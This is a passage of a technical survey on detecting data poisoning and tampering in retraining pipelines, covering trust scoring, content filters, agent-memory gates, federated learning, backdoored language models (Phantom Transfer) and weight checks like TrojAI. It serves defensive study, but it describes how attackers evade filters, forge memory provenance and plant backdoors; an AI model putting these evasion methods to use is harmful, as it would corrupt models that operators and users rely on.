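An attacker can also send good data until the source is trusted, then send poisoned data. After 198 good batches and no bad ones, a source has a belief of 198/200, or 0.99. Ten bad batches lower it only to 198/210, or 0.94. If each bad batch contained 25 poisoned documents, the source would have delivered 250, which was enough to create the gibberish backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments. A pipeline that required a belief of at least 0.9 would accept 21 bad batches before it rejected one.

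Even this assumes that the pipeline recognises each bad batch when it arrives. If a poisoned batch passes every check, the pipeline counts it as good and raises the source's reputation.

The evidence formula gives good and bad batches the same weight, however long ago they arrived. People usually react more strongly to betrayal than to good behavior. Song and Barber describe trust as something that builds gradually through good interactions and can fall quickly after deception.

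A common remedy is a forgetting factor. Before adding each new result, the pipeline multiplies all earlier evidence by a number slightly below one, so recent behaviour counts for more. The table shows how the choice of factor affects the source in the example:

| Forgetting factor | Belief after 198 good batches | After one bad batch | After ten bad batches | After 20 more good batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
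| 1 (no forgetting) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| 0.9 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.77 |

With a factor of 0.9, the pipeline quickly lowers its trust in a source that starts sending bad data, but it never retains more than about ten batches' worth of evidence. Belief in a perfect source therefore cannot rise above 0.83, and one honest mistake lowers it to 0.75. Evidence of bad behaviour also fades, so twenty good batches restore most of the trust that an attacker lost. An attacker who sends one bad batch in every ten can keep the belief above 0.7 indefinitely.

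Another option is to count each bad batch more heavily. If each one counts as 20 pieces of bad evidence, ten of them reduce the belief from 0.99 to 0.495, and the pipeline doesn't need to forget anything. But false alarms then do more harm to honest sources. If the check on each batch had a false-positive rate of 15.5%, like Dolejš and colleagues' malware filter, the belief for an honest source would be about 0.21 after 100 batches, compared with 0.83 if good and bad results counted equally. An operator should therefore know the check's false-positive rate before choosing a penalty.

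### Carrying trust from the data into the weights

Opinions about data don't directly show how far to trust a model trained on that data. PaTAS, which Ouattara and colleagues revised in 2026, addresses this by assigning each weight in a neural network an opinion about whether reliable evidence supports that weight. The calculation runs alongside the network and does not change its predictions.

Networks train on small batches of examples. For each batch, the training procedure calculates a gradient for every weight, which indicates how strongly the batch pushes that weight to change. PaTAS then updates its opinions as follows:

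1. It combines the opinions on all the labels in the batch into one.
2. For each neuron, a unit that adds up weighted inputs, it counts the incoming weights with gradients below a threshold as good evidence and the others as bad evidence. A neuron with 24 small gradients and 6 large ones gets (24, 6, 2)/32, or about (0.75, 0.19, 0.06).
3. It adjusts this opinion for trust in the labels, so that evidence from doubtful labels counts for less.
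4. It merges the result into the opinion on each weight that enters the neuron.
5. It multiplies each weight's opinion by a cautious combination of the opinions on the weight's input and on the labels. The combination takes the lower belief and the higher disbelief. For example, (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) and (0.8, 0.15, 0.05) give (0.5, 0.15, 0.35).

The gradient test is based on the idea that once training has settled, trusted data should no longer produce large gradients for a well-supported weight. Ouattara and colleagues acknowledge that this measure is imperfect, because the learning rate and random differences between batches also affect gradients.

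When the network makes a prediction, PaTAS discounts the opinion on each input by the opinion on the weight applied to that input, then averages the results at each neuron. As in ordinary discounting, an untrusted weight adds uncertainty but not disbelief to the final opinion.

The main security test used images of handwritten digits. The researchers poisoned a third of the training images by adding a small patch in one corner and swapping the labels of the patched sixes and nines. The trained network misclassified 99% of sixes with the patch but recognised 97.6% of clean ones. With a patch of 4 by 4 pixels, PaTAS gave a trust value (the belief part of the opinion) of 0.90 for the digit three, which was not a target, and 0.58 for the digit six. When it used only the neurons active for each image, the values were 0.88 and 0.50, and the gap persisted across ten training runs.

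However, the researchers used what they call oracle opinions in this test. They knew which pixels and labels they had corrupted, and set PaTAS to distrust exactly those. Its lower trust in the digit six is much less surprising because they had already told it that many of the labels for sixes were wrong.

Ouattara and colleagues also tried opinions estimated from how closely each pixel matched the usual range in the training data. The gap remained, with 0.78 for three and 0.50 for six. But the main text describes estimates only for the inputs, so it is unclear whether the opinions on the training labels were estimated too.

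The estimates also separated patched images from clean ones perfectly when the researchers fitted them on clean data. Fitting them on the poisoned training set lowered the chance of ranking a patched image as more suspicious than a clean one to 73% for one digit and 67% for the other, where guessing would give 50%.

### An alarm for corrupted labels

In another test, PaTAS had no information about which labels were wrong. The researchers changed a share of the digit labels at random, trained a network and measured its overall trust value. They compared this value with a simpler check, which counts how many training labels contradict the trained model's confident predictions.

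| Labels changed | Test accuracy | PaTAS trust | Labels that contradict the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97.9% | 0.998 | 0.1% |
| 10% | 94.7% | 0.682 | 9.9% |
| 30% | 93.7% | 0.682 | 28.8% |
| 50% | 82.8% | 0.681 | 46.1% |

Trust fell by 31.7% at the lowest rate of wrong labels tested and stayed almost the same at higher rates. It shows whether wrong labels are present but not how common they are, because at a 10% rate practically every batch of 128 images contains at least one. At a 0.1% rate, only about 12% of batches would. The experiment did not test rates that low, so it is unclear whether a drop in trust would reveal a small, targeted attack.

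The simpler check recovered the true rate almost exactly. It needs the training data, which most retraining pipelines have, so it is probably the better choice for finding random label errors. PaTAS could be useful to someone who receives a model with its trust values but not its training data. They would also need a reference value from a healthy run of the same network design, because trust values depend on the design and the gradient threshold. For a small network trained on trusted breast-cancer records, trust was 0.88 with one threshold and 0.62 with another.

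The result also depends heavily on the operator's opinions. In the breast-cancer experiment, the researchers assigned two different opinions to the same noisy training set. Trust was 0.28 when they called the data completely unknown and 0.11 when they used the opinion (0.25, 0.25, 0.5), although the noise and the network's accuracy were the same. Part of the reason is that disbelief accumulates when PaTAS multiplies opinions. If that step alone added a disbelief of 0.01 at every update, total disbelief would reach 0.95 after 300 updates. Ouattara and colleagues regard this as a safety feature, but if a pipeline carried opinions from one retraining round to the next, slight disbelief in each round could eventually make every model look untrustworthy.

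All the networks in these tests were small, and the method does not yet cover transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Updating the opinions during training slowed it from about 2,200 steps a second to about 7, although an operator could calculate them after training instead. There is also no proven limit on what an attacker can do. The threat model assumes that the attacker cannot influence the trust assessments of data with known provenance, so it excludes an attacker who first earns a good reputation.

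### Learning from live traffic without a clean start

*WAPP*, the web-firewall design published in September 2026, addresses the case where a new system has no reputations or reference set to rely on. It learns what normal input looks like for each field in a web form and blocks everything else, so an attacker can try to make malicious characters look normal.

When the system learned from all traffic, a few poisoned records were enough to make the firewall admit attacks. On a username field with 990 honest training records, about two poisoned records led it to admit 17% of attack requests on average, about five led it to admit half, and ten led it to admit all of them.

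The trust filter uses seven signals, none of which needs earlier clean data. It removes requests that an existing firewall has flagged, and bans their source after three flags. It learns only from requests that the application answered successfully. It also requires at least 50 observations from 50 different internet addresses, spread over at least 12 hours. An optional cap limits how many records one address can contribute. Finally, the learned rule allows a special character, such as a quotation mark, only if it appears in at least 90% of the values for that field.

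In a test with 1,080 clean records and 116 poisoned ones, the full filter reduced admitted attack requests from 23 of 66 to 6. The paper's combined measure of resilience, which also counts how many learned rules admit any attack, rose from 53% to 90%. An older method that profiles web requests reached 62%.

The researchers then tested every combination of signals to work out how much each contributed to the improvement of 37 percentage points:

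| Signal | Contribution in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Special characters must be common | 14.9 |
| No flag from the existing firewall | 9.7 |
| Successful response from the application | 9.7 |
| Enough different addresses | 0.9 |
| Enough observations | 0.9 |
| Spread over enough time | 0.9 |
| Cap on each address | 0 |

Counting sources therefore helped very little. An attack designed to pass the checks on sources and timing did so by using 60 addresses and lasting more than 12 hours. The content rule still stopped it, because the attacker's special character never appeared in more than half of the values and the rule required 90%.

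The character rule is also the main cause of false positives. With the default settings, the firewall blocked 12 of 15 legitimate usernames in one test and every legitimate comment in another. It blocked "Great product, arrived on time!" because too few comments contained a comma or an exclamation mark. Lowering the requirement from 90% to 10% solved the problem for a separate set of 43 usernames, and the firewall still blocked all 13 real attacks. But a character that appears in half of the values, as in the 60-address attack, would meet a 10% requirement.

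*WAPP* also gives each learned rule a confidence score based on the number of addresses, observations and active hours behind it. One rule with a high score (0.77) blocked 28 of the 43 legitimate usernames. The score measured the amount of evidence for a rule, not whether the rule was safe to use. The paper therefore recommends testing each rule on representative traffic before enforcing it.

### A provenance gate for an agent's memory

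Some AI agents learn without changing their weights. They write lessons from past tasks into a memory and consult it later. Anything the agent reads can end up in this memory, so an attacker can try to plant a false lesson there. Wu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Forget to Improve*, built a system called CURATOR that decides which lessons to keep, share with other agents or accept from them. It gives each entry a score:

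score = (expected value − λ × expected harm) / size in bytes

The setting λ determines how heavily expected harm counts. Expected harm includes a provenance risk, which depends on whether the entry came from outside, another agent or the agent's own experience. It also depends on how often later sessions have reinforced the entry and how closely the text resembles an injected instruction. The weights of these features are fixed, so an attacker cannot shift them by feeding the system misleading examples.

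The researchers tested the system on two small computers that controlled robot arms and exchanged lessons with a larger one. Using the provenance risk cut the success rate of attacks through shared lessons from 64% to 3% without reducing the quality of ordinary work. In the main software benchmark, with four poisoned entries, that rate fell from 75% to zero. Judging entries only by their usefulness gave almost no protection, because the attackers had written the poisoned entries to look useful.

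These figures do not show how much of the protection came from knowing the source, because the comparison removes origin, reinforcement and resemblance to an instruction at once. Honest lessons from other agents also come from outside, and Wu and colleagues explain that the gate admits them partly because they don't look like instructions.

They also tested an attacker who could make an entry look as if it came from the agent's own experience. With 15 such entries, the attack's success rate rose to 30%. The other features still gave some protection. Signed origin records would make this forgery harder. An operator can also delete a bad entry from memory so that the agent can't consult it again, which isn't an option once poison has reached a model's weights.

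## Experiments that score data by its content and effect

A source with a good record can still send poisoned data, and data from the open web often has no useful record. An operator can instead examine the data directly by measuring how much an item differs from the others or how it would change the model.

### Distance from the rest of the data

The simplest check discards the items that lie farthest from the others. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five versions on two-class problems such as spam filtering. Each version scores an item by one of these measures:

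- its distance from the centroid (the average) of its class
- the same distance, measured only along the line between the two centroids
- its distance from its fifth-nearest neighbour
- its distance from the few directions that account for most of the variation in the data
- the error that a model trained on all the data makes on it

The operator then discards a fixed share of the items with the highest scores, such as 5% of each class.

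All five scores depend on data that may already contain poison. Six identical poisoned items would each have five neighbours at distance zero, so the neighbour check would rate them as more normal than almost any clean item. A few items cannot shift a centroid much in one round, but an attacker can move it over many rounds, as in the running-mean example.

### Training with and without an item

RONI, short for "Reject On Negative Impact", directly measures whether a training item harms a model. The operator trains one model with the item and one without it, and rejects the item if it lowers accuracy on trusted examples.

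This is too slow for a busy stream. At the malware arrival rate Dolejš and colleagues cite, a single machine has about 0.15 seconds to train and test a model for each file. Testing 1,000 files together takes only one comparison, but the operator must then accept or reject all 1,000. Accuracy is also a coarse measure. With 1,000 test examples, the smallest possible change is 0.1 percentage points, and one poisoned document out of 250 may have no visible effect on its own.

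### Internal activations and influence

A neural network's activations are the numbers that its internal layers compute for an input. Poisoned items that share a trigger often produce similar activations even when they look different to a person. Activation clustering groups the items of each class by their activations and treats a small, separate group as suspicious. A related method, spectral signatures, finds the direction in which the activations vary most. It scores each item by its squared distance from the class average along that direction and removes the items with the highest scores.

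Suppose 95 clean items sit at position 0 along this direction and five poisoned ones sit at 10. The average is 0.5, so clean items score 0.25 and poisoned ones 90.25. With 40 clean items and 60 poisoned ones, the average is 6. Clean items then score 36 and poisoned ones 16, so the method would remove the clean data.

An attacker who cannot supply most of a large data set might still supply most of one small batch. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) points out that most standard defences assume only a small share of the data is poisoned, and concludes that they do not suit continual learning, in which a model trains on a series of data sets.

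Influence estimates approximate RONI by comparing gradients instead of retraining. The simplest estimate takes the gradients for a trusted example and the new item, multiplies them weight by weight and adds up the products. For a model with two weights, gradients of (1, 2) and (2, −3) give 2 − 6 = −4. The negative result means a small training step on the new item would raise the error on the trusted example. But if no trusted example contains a backdoor's trigger, the items that plant the backdoor may appear harmless.

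The costs in a continuous stream differ widely:

| Check | Work for each new item | Other work |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from centroid | One distance calculation | Updating the centroids |
| Distance from neighbours | A search through stored items | Maintaining a searchable index |
| RONI | Training and testing a model | Keeping a trusted test set |
| Activations | One pass through a trained network | Regrouping the data, and recomputing activations when the model changes |
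| Influence | One gradient, about as much work as a training step | Recomputing gradients for the trusted examples |

### Scoring updates in federated learning

A server in federated learning sees only the participants' updates, not their data. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, score these updates against one that the server calculates from its own reference set, which can have fewer than 100 examples. Each round works as follows:

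1. The server trains the current model on the reference set and records the resulting update.
2. It calculates the cosine similarity between its own update and each participant's. This is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.
3. It gives each participant a trust score of max(0, cosine similarity).
4. It rescales every update to the same length as its own.
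5. It averages the rescaled updates, weighted by their trust scores.

Suppose three participants have similarities of 0.8, 0.5 and −0.6. FLTrust gives them trust scores of 0.8, 0.5 and 0, so they get 62%, 38% and 0% of the weight. Suppose also that the server's update and the first two participants' updates have length 1, but the third's has length 10. A plain average would move the model by (0.8 + 0.5 − 6) / 3 = −1.57 along the server's direction, which is backwards. FLTrust would move it forwards by (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 1.3 = 0.68.

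FLTrust adds little computation, since the server trains once per round and then needs little more than one similarity calculation per update. It also worked well against an attacker who knew the defence and the server's own update. In a test on handwritten digits, the error rate was 4% even when 60% of the participants colluded, the same as for plain averaging with no attack. That attacker only tried to raise the overall error rate, however, and FLTrust sometimes failed to stop the backdoor in Zhang and colleagues' later experiments.

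Honest participants can score badly because the trust score measures agreement with the reference set. A hospital that treats mostly elderly patients may need changes to the model that training on the reference set would not produce. If its similarity is −0.6, it gets the same zero score as an attacker and has no effect on the model. Cao and colleagues prove a limit on the damage from any number of malicious participants, but the proof assumes that the reference set and all the participants' data come from the same distribution, which excludes the unusual hospital. The limit also loosens as the number of weights grows relative to the number of reference examples, so it is weak for a large network with 100 examples.

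Comparing participants with one another causes similar problems. In *Trust-Based Anomaly Detection in Federated Edge Learning*, Zatsarenko, Chuprov and colleagues simulated ten participants with transaction data from different banks and poisoned two of them. They based trust on how far each participant's model lay from the centre of the group. After the first round, both poisoned participants had a trust value of 0, but two unpoisoned ones had only 0.156 and 0.109, so a cutoff of 0.2 would have excluded all four.

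The method also rescales the distances so that the farthest participant is at distance 1, where trust is zero. So even with no attacker, an honest participant would start with no trust.

### Attacks built to pass the filters

None of the earlier attacks that Koh and colleagues tried got past their five filters, so they designed three that did. With 3% poisoned data, the error rate of a linear classifier rose from 3% to 24% on the Enron spam data and from 12% to 29% on film reviews.

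One of the attacks first chooses "decoy" weights that fit the training data well but do badly on the test data. It then searches for poisoned items that would pass every filter and lead training to those weights. The resulting model has low error on the poisoned items, so discarding high-error items doesn't remove them. For some common two-class models, copies of only two distinct items can do as much damage as a more varied set.

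The attacker had significant advantages, including access to the clean training data, the test set and the training method. A person might also have noticed poisoned items that the automatic filters missed. Still, the experiment shows that a defence's success against older attacks can be poor evidence that it will stop an adaptive attacker.

An attacker can also change how often features occur together while keeping the frequency of each feature the same. Mohus, Li and Yang (2025) did this to image generators in *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning*. Suppose 100 photographs are split evenly among the four combinations of two yes-or-no features, such as smiling and wearing glasses. The attacker adds the second feature to ten photographs that have only the first, and removes it from ten that have only the second. Each feature still appears in 50 photographs, but the correlation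 between them has risen from 0 to 0.4.

The Population Stability Index, which Katalay and colleagues' pipeline uses to monitor features, would stay at zero for both. The operator could check pairs of features instead, but a commonly used Windows malware dataset has 2,381 features and therefore about 2.8 million pairs. An attacker could then change combinations of three features instead.

### TraceGuard and filters for web-scale data

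Li, Xiao and colleagues argue in *TraceGuard* (September 2026) that a small number of poisoned items must push the model in the same direction to have any effect, and that this shared effect leaves patterns in the data that an attacker cannot easily avoid. Their filter is for pairs of images and text. It calculates six measures, including whether similar images have similar captions, how often a phrase recurs, and whether deleting a phrase makes a caption fit better with those of similar images. It then finds items that rank high on several combinations of these measures and determines how many to remove.

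Across 19 attack set-ups, the filter removed on average 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean data. The next-best filter at removing poison removed 46.9% of it and 23.0% of the clean data. After training on the filtered data, the attack's success measure was at most 1% in 13 of the 19 set-ups.

In one set-up, the filter removed 91% of the poisoned items, but the attack's success rate still rose slightly, from 93.1% to 94.0%. This fits Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned items can matter more than their share of the training data. Operators should therefore check what share of the poisoned items a filter catches and also test the model trained on the filtered data.

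Li and colleagues also tested attackers who knew how the filter works. In one attack, using two alternative phrasings cut the share of poison removed to 12.7% and raised the attack's success rate after filtering from 1.6% to 16.5%, which shows that an attacker can sometimes hide enough of the shared pattern and still do damage. In another, changing both images and text hid 99% of the poison, but the attack's success rate without any filter fell from 87.4% to 8.1%. This supports the argument that hiding the shared pattern weakens the attack.

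The filter also missed the poison in one attack at all four rates the researchers tested below 5%. Many realistic attacks would fall in that range, as Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor did.

Even without poisoned data, the filter removed 5% to 10% of the data in single-source data sets and 20% of the data in one that combined several sources. A retraining pipeline usually combines several feeds, and most of its batches are probably clean. If the pipeline filtered all its stored data again in every round and lost 5% each time, only about 60% of the original data would remain after ten rounds. Filtering each batch only once would avoid this repeated loss.

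*Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, June 2026) instead describes a detector that learns from examples of poisoned data. It is designed for image collections that software selects without human labels. A pre-trained model, ImageBind, turns each image into a list of numbers, and a simple classifier decides whether the image is poisoned. Gupta and Passerone tested four types of classifier on 176,200 images and three attacks. A support vector machine, which separates two classes with a boundary, did best, including on images from data sets it had not trained on.

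Gupta and Passerone propose adding detectors to the group to cover new attacks. Someone first has to discover each attack and collect examples of it, so this approach suits known attacks better than new ones. False alarms also accumulate. If ten detectors each wrongly flag 1% of clean images, and their mistakes are independent, together they flag 9.6%. LAION-5B, one of the collections that motivate the work, has 5.85 billion image-text pairs, so a 1% false-positive rate would mean discarding about 58 million.

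### Poison that filters cannot find

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that leaves no suspicious items in the training data to remove. They told a language model to love a particular target, such as the United Kingdom, and to answer ordinary questions briefly. They then deleted every answer that mentioned the target or seemed to favour it. The remaining answers looked harmless. One, for example, described an API as "A software intermediary". Other models trained on these answers still came to favour the target.

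The researchers measured this preference with 50 questions of the form "Name your favourite…". The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini named the target after different defences. Models trained on clean data almost never named it.

| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal of 10% of the data | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Activation clustering | 56% | 64% | 49% | 30% |
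| Spectral signatures | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% |
| Language model told about the attack | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Classifier trained on the same poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |
| Paraphrasing every answer | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |

None of the 11 data-level defences that the researchers tried stopped the attack. Two of the filters caught every poisoned item in a more conventional backdoor attack, so the failure was not simply due to weak filters. A language model that had not been told about the attack under study flagged at most 1.2% of its poisoned answers, compared with 7.8% of clean ones.

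On this model, paraphrasing cut three of the four rates by more than half, though Draganov and colleagues describe the reductions as marginal. It worked less well on the larger GPT-4.1, where the rate for Reagan fell only from 80% to 60%. Each figure is based on 50 questions, so small differences may be due to chance.

In the main experiments, all of the training data were poisoned, so methods that look for an unusual minority, such as spectral signatures, had no clean majority for comparison. The attack's strength depended on the share of data that was poisoned, since 2,000 poisoned answers out of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. This differs from Souly and colleagues' results and suggests that adding trusted data would weaken the attack. Reducing the poisoned share to half might not be enough, though, because a version with a trigger worked when 50% of the data were poisoned,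 even after filtering or paraphrasing.

The paper concludes that operators cannot rely on data-level defences alone and should add provenance checks and tests of the trained model. The experiments support this conclusion for attacks that change a model's preferences. They did not test whether the same method could teach a model to write insecure code or leak passwords, or whether human reviewers would notice anything odd. Asking the trained models direct questions revealed the simple version of the attack but was much less effective against the version with a trigger.

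### Telling drift from poison

In a retraining pipeline, all these filters can discard real changes in the data, because those changes also look unusual. Suppose a new malware family makes up 4% of today's incoming files and differs from everything in the training set. A filter that discards the most unusual 5% could remove every example of the new family, and the retrained detector would learn nothing about it.

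CADE, one of the drift detectors that Yang and colleagues attacked, scores a file by comparing its distance from a class's centre with the typical distance for that class. Their pipeline adds the highest-scoring files to the training set, whereas an outlier filter based on distance from the centre would tend to discard them.

In *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, Korycki and Krawczyk (2020) argue that existing drift detectors cannot tell real drift from drift faked by an attacker. They distinguish between scattered poisoned records, which mainly interfere with learning a real change, and groups of poisoned records that together imitate a new pattern. Such a group can trigger retraining when nothing has changed, or cancel out a real change by shifting the model in the opposite direction. Poisoned records can also take up the time of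 the experts who label unusual data.

One drift detector is a small neural network that learns to reconstruct recent records. It signals drift when the trend in its reconstruction errors changes. To resist poisoned data, it limits the effect of extreme records on its training and ignores features that look corrupted. Experiments compared it with five standard detectors on 12 data streams. One test gave 5% to 25% of the records wrong labels, and the other inserted 10 to 100 artificial patterns of 250 records each.

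The new detector ranked first on all 12 streams in both tests. The published robustness scores are hard to interpret because the paper's formula defines them as a loss, yet higher values count as better. But the new detector also had better accuracy results when labels were wrong, and its accuracy did not fall sharply even when 25% of the labels were wrong.

These attacks did not adapt to the detector. Korycki and Krawczyk also assume that real drift becomes more common over time, while hostile records usually remain a small share of the stream and may come in bursts. This is reasonable for a short attack, but a patient attacker can imitate a slow, lasting change. The detector may therefore be better at separating temporary changes from permanent ones than hostile changes from honest ones.

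Poison that is present from the start may cause no drift. In Nwokoye and colleagues' experiments with noisy training records, one learner's drift detector raised no alarms on clean data, 24 alarms when 40% of the records were noisy, and none when all of them were noisy. The detector probably raised no alarms on the fully noisy stream because the noise level stayed the same throughout.

A change in the incoming data may be a sign of an attack if it seems aimed at the model. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) notes that most drift detectors treat drift as independent of the deployed classifier, whereas an attacker chooses changes that affect it. A group of new records that all lie just across the model's decision boundary might therefore deserve more suspicion than a general shift. This is weak evidence, though, because malware writers also change their programs to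 evade the current detector, and the pipeline needs to learn from those programs.

If an attacker can produce records that look exactly like real drift, no check of the content alone can separate the two. The operator needs other evidence, such as trustworthy labels or knowledge of the source. For example, the operator could hold back unusual data and have experts check a random sample. If 5% of the held items are poisoned, a sample of 100 will include at least one poisoned item more than 99% of the time. But if only 250 out of 22,400 are poisoned, a sample of that size will miss them all about a third of the time. Both figures assume that the experts recognise any poisoned item they check.

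### Rejecting, down-weighting or purifying data

Giving suspicious data less weight may seem like a good compromise between accepting and rejecting it. Suppose a batch has 900 familiar records, 90 that reflect a real change and 10 poisoned ones, and a filter finds the last 100 equally unusual. The operator's choice has these effects:

| Response to the 100 unusual records | Share of weight for the real change | Share of weight for poison |
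|---|---|---|
| Accept | 9% | 1% |
| Reduce to one tenth of normal weight | 1% | 0.1% |
| Reject | 0% | 0% |

Down-weighting reduces the poison's influence but slows learning about the real change by the same proportion. The real change still gets nine times as much total weight as the poison, however low the weight is set. To improve that ratio, the operator needs a score that separates the two, such as one based on a reliable handling record.

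Purification keeps suspicious items but alters them to remove any hidden effect. *Mendata* (Huang, Gong and Reiter, 2023) does this for images, using a mostly clean reference set. It makes small changes to the other images so that their features, as measured by a pre-trained network, follow a distribution closer to the reference set's. The difference is measured by the Wasserstein distance, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. The method minimises the sum of this Wasserstein distance and a penalty for changing the images too much, alternating between training a network to estimate the distance and adjusting the images to reduce it.

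In the experiments, models trained on the purified images were accurate and usually free of the attacker's intended behaviour, even when the reference set contained a little poison. The method removed hidden behaviour more reliably than an earlier purification method, with similar accuracy. It leaves labels unchanged, so it cannot repair mislabelled files like those in Dolejš and colleagues' malware experiment. It can also remove the hidden marks that some owners add to their images to detect unauthorised training.

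In a retraining pipeline, purification could also erase part of the drift. If a camera network's reference photographs all date from summer, the method would push the features of the first winter photographs towards those of summer photographs, and the model would learn less about snow. To prevent this, the operator would first have to add checked winter photographs to the reference set.

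## Experiments that look for tampering in the weights

Filters miss some poisoned data, and they cannot stop an attacker who changes the model after training. Either way, the model ends up with weights that untampered training would not have produced. Several groups have tested ways to detect such changes in the weights, before release or while the model is running.

### Changes in memory after the file check

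A signature covers the weights file on disk. To use the model, a server copies the weights into the memory of a graphics processor (GPU), where they may stay for days. If someone changes that copy, the file on disk still matches its hash and signature.

In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) showed that an attacker can change a model's weights without permission to write to the model. They used Rowhammer, in which very frequent access to one part of a memory chip disturbs neighbouring cells and flips bits there. They caused eight bit flips on an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation card also available in the cloud. A single flip in each of five well-known image classifiers was enough to cut its accuracy by 56% to 80%.

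One bit can do this much damage because of how computers store fractions. In the 16-bit format the researchers attacked, five bits hold an exponent. Flipping the highest of these from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. A weight of 0.5 becomes 32,768, which outweighs everything else the neuron adds up.

The attacker had to run programs on the same GPU as the victim, for example on a cloud card that customers take turns using. The researchers also assumed that the card's error-correcting memory was off. This feature stores extra bits that let the GPU repair one flipped bit in a small block of data and detect two. Cloud customers can switch it off to free memory and avoid a possible slowdown.

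Error correction, which NVIDIA had recommended as the main defence against the earlier attacks, is no longer sufficient. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) raised the number of bit flips on the same type of card from 16 per gigabyte to about 114,000, measured with error correction off. At that rate, two or three flips sometimes fall in the same block. With error correction on, the attack crashed the card about once an hour. It also let an ordinary user gain higher privileges on the machine. An intruder with enough privileges could presumably rewrite any weights in memory.

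Both studies tested cards with GDDR6 memory. The largest data-centre GPUs use another type, so the flip rates may not apply to them. Error correction is still useful as an alarm because the GPU counts the errors it repairs. A sudden rise in that count would be a good reason to reload the weights from the signed file and find out who else is using the card.

Accuracy monitoring would quickly reveal a 56% drop, but it would probably not reveal the backdoors that researchers planted with bit flips in earlier studies cited by Lin and colleagues.

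### Run-time checksums

An hourly hash of the weights in memory would miss an attacker who changes them just after one check and restores them before the next. *RADAR* (2021) cites an attack that evades periodic checks, and proposes checking the weights during normal use instead. Standard fingerprints such as MD5 and CRC would take too long, so it uses a simpler checksum.

One method divides the weights in each layer into groups and keeps a checksum for every group. It recalculates the checksums while the model runs and looks for any that have changed. The weights in a group were k places apart in the layer's original order. With 12 weights and k = 4, one group contains weights 1, 5 and 9, the next contains 2, 6 and 10, and so on.

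The spacing makes it harder for changes to cancel out. Suppose the checksum is a plain sum, and an attacker raises weight 1 by 64 and lowers weight 2 by 64. The sum stays the same if both weights are in one group, but two checksums change if they are in different groups. An attacker who knows that k is 4 could change weights 1 and 5 instead, so a plain sum would protect the model only while the grouping stayed secret.

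In a simulated computer system, *RADAR* added less than 1% to prediction time. It can also restore much of the lost accuracy after it finds a change. Its checksum exploits the characteristics of one attack, which searches for the few bits that do the most damage when flipped, so its good results against that attack are weaker evidence that it would work against an attacker who makes many small changes.

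In a retraining pipeline, every release needs new checksums. The pipeline should calculate them from the signed file, because checksums taken from memory after an attack would match the altered weights. They need protected storage, or the attacker could change them too. Like a file hash, checksums cannot detect a backdoor planted during training.

### How TrojAI tested detectors

Much of the evidence on finding backdoors in finished models comes from TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes its results. From 2020, the test teams trained 19,264 models, about half of them with a backdoor, or trojan. Competing research teams wrote programs to identify the models with backdoors.

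The contest ran in rounds, each on one task, such as recognising street signs or detecting malware. In most rounds, the organisers divided the models into three sets: training, test and holdout. They published the training models with the answers, but kept the test models on a server at NIST, where the teams' programs ran without internet access. Teams could submit a new program about every 12 hours, so they might have tuned their programs to the test models by trial and error. The organisers used the holdout models to check for this.

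This arrangement prevented people from solving the problem by hand and let the organisers use triggers the teams had never seen. Later rounds provided fewer training models, sometimes only one clean model and one with a trojan.

At first, the main score was cross-entropy, which is −ln(p), where p is the probability that the detector gave to the correct answer. Lower is better, and a detector that always answers 50% scores 0.69. A detector that gives a clean model a 90% chance of containing a trojan scores 2.3, and one that gives it 99.9% scores 6.9 for the same wrong verdict. Teams learned to avoid extreme answers, and the organisers eventually made ROC AUC the main score. It measures the chance that a detector ranks a trojaned model above a clean one.

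A high AUC isn't enough to show that a detector would work as a release gate. A gate needs a threshold, and nearly all the candidates it checks will probably be clean. A model like Composer, retrained every five hours, produces about 1,750 candidates a year. A detector that wrongly flags 10% of clean models would hold up about 175 of them, perhaps in a year with no real attacks.

### Statistics on the weights

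Weight analysis looks for traces of a backdoor without running the model. Unlike PaTAS, which bases its trust in weights on opinions about the data, it needs no information about the training data. A typical detector works like this:

1. For each layer, it calculates statistics such as the smallest and largest weights, their mean and spread, and the layer's singular values, which measure how strongly the layer stretches its input in different directions.
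2. It does this for many models that the developers know to be clean or trojaned.
3. It trains an ordinary classifier to separate the two groups.
4. It applies the classifier to the statistics of a new model.

Some tampering leaves a trace in the final layer of an image classifier, where each class has its own row of weights. If a trigger works on any image, the classifier has to assign a much wider range of features to the target class than to the others, so large positive weights build up in that class's row. One TrojAI team summed each row and applied a standard test for a single outlier. If nine rows each sum to between 1 and 2 and the tenth sums to 6, the tenth class is probably the attacker's target.

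Weight analysis is usually fast. In six of seven rounds, one team's detector processed all the models in 9 to 50 minutes, but the other round took 34 hours. Weight analysis tends to work less well on larger models, where an attacker can spread a backdoor over many small changes. Its success also depends on having suitable examples, and the proofs about undetectable backdoors show that no detector can catch everything.

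Models trained from different random starting weights are harder to compare. The neurons in a layer can swap places without affecting the network's answers, so a weight in a given position may have a different role in each model. One team sorted the weights in each layer by size before comparing models. This raised the AUC from 0.54, barely better than guessing, to 0.87 for digit classifiers trained from random starting weights, and from 0.44 to 0.90 for traffic-sign classifiers.

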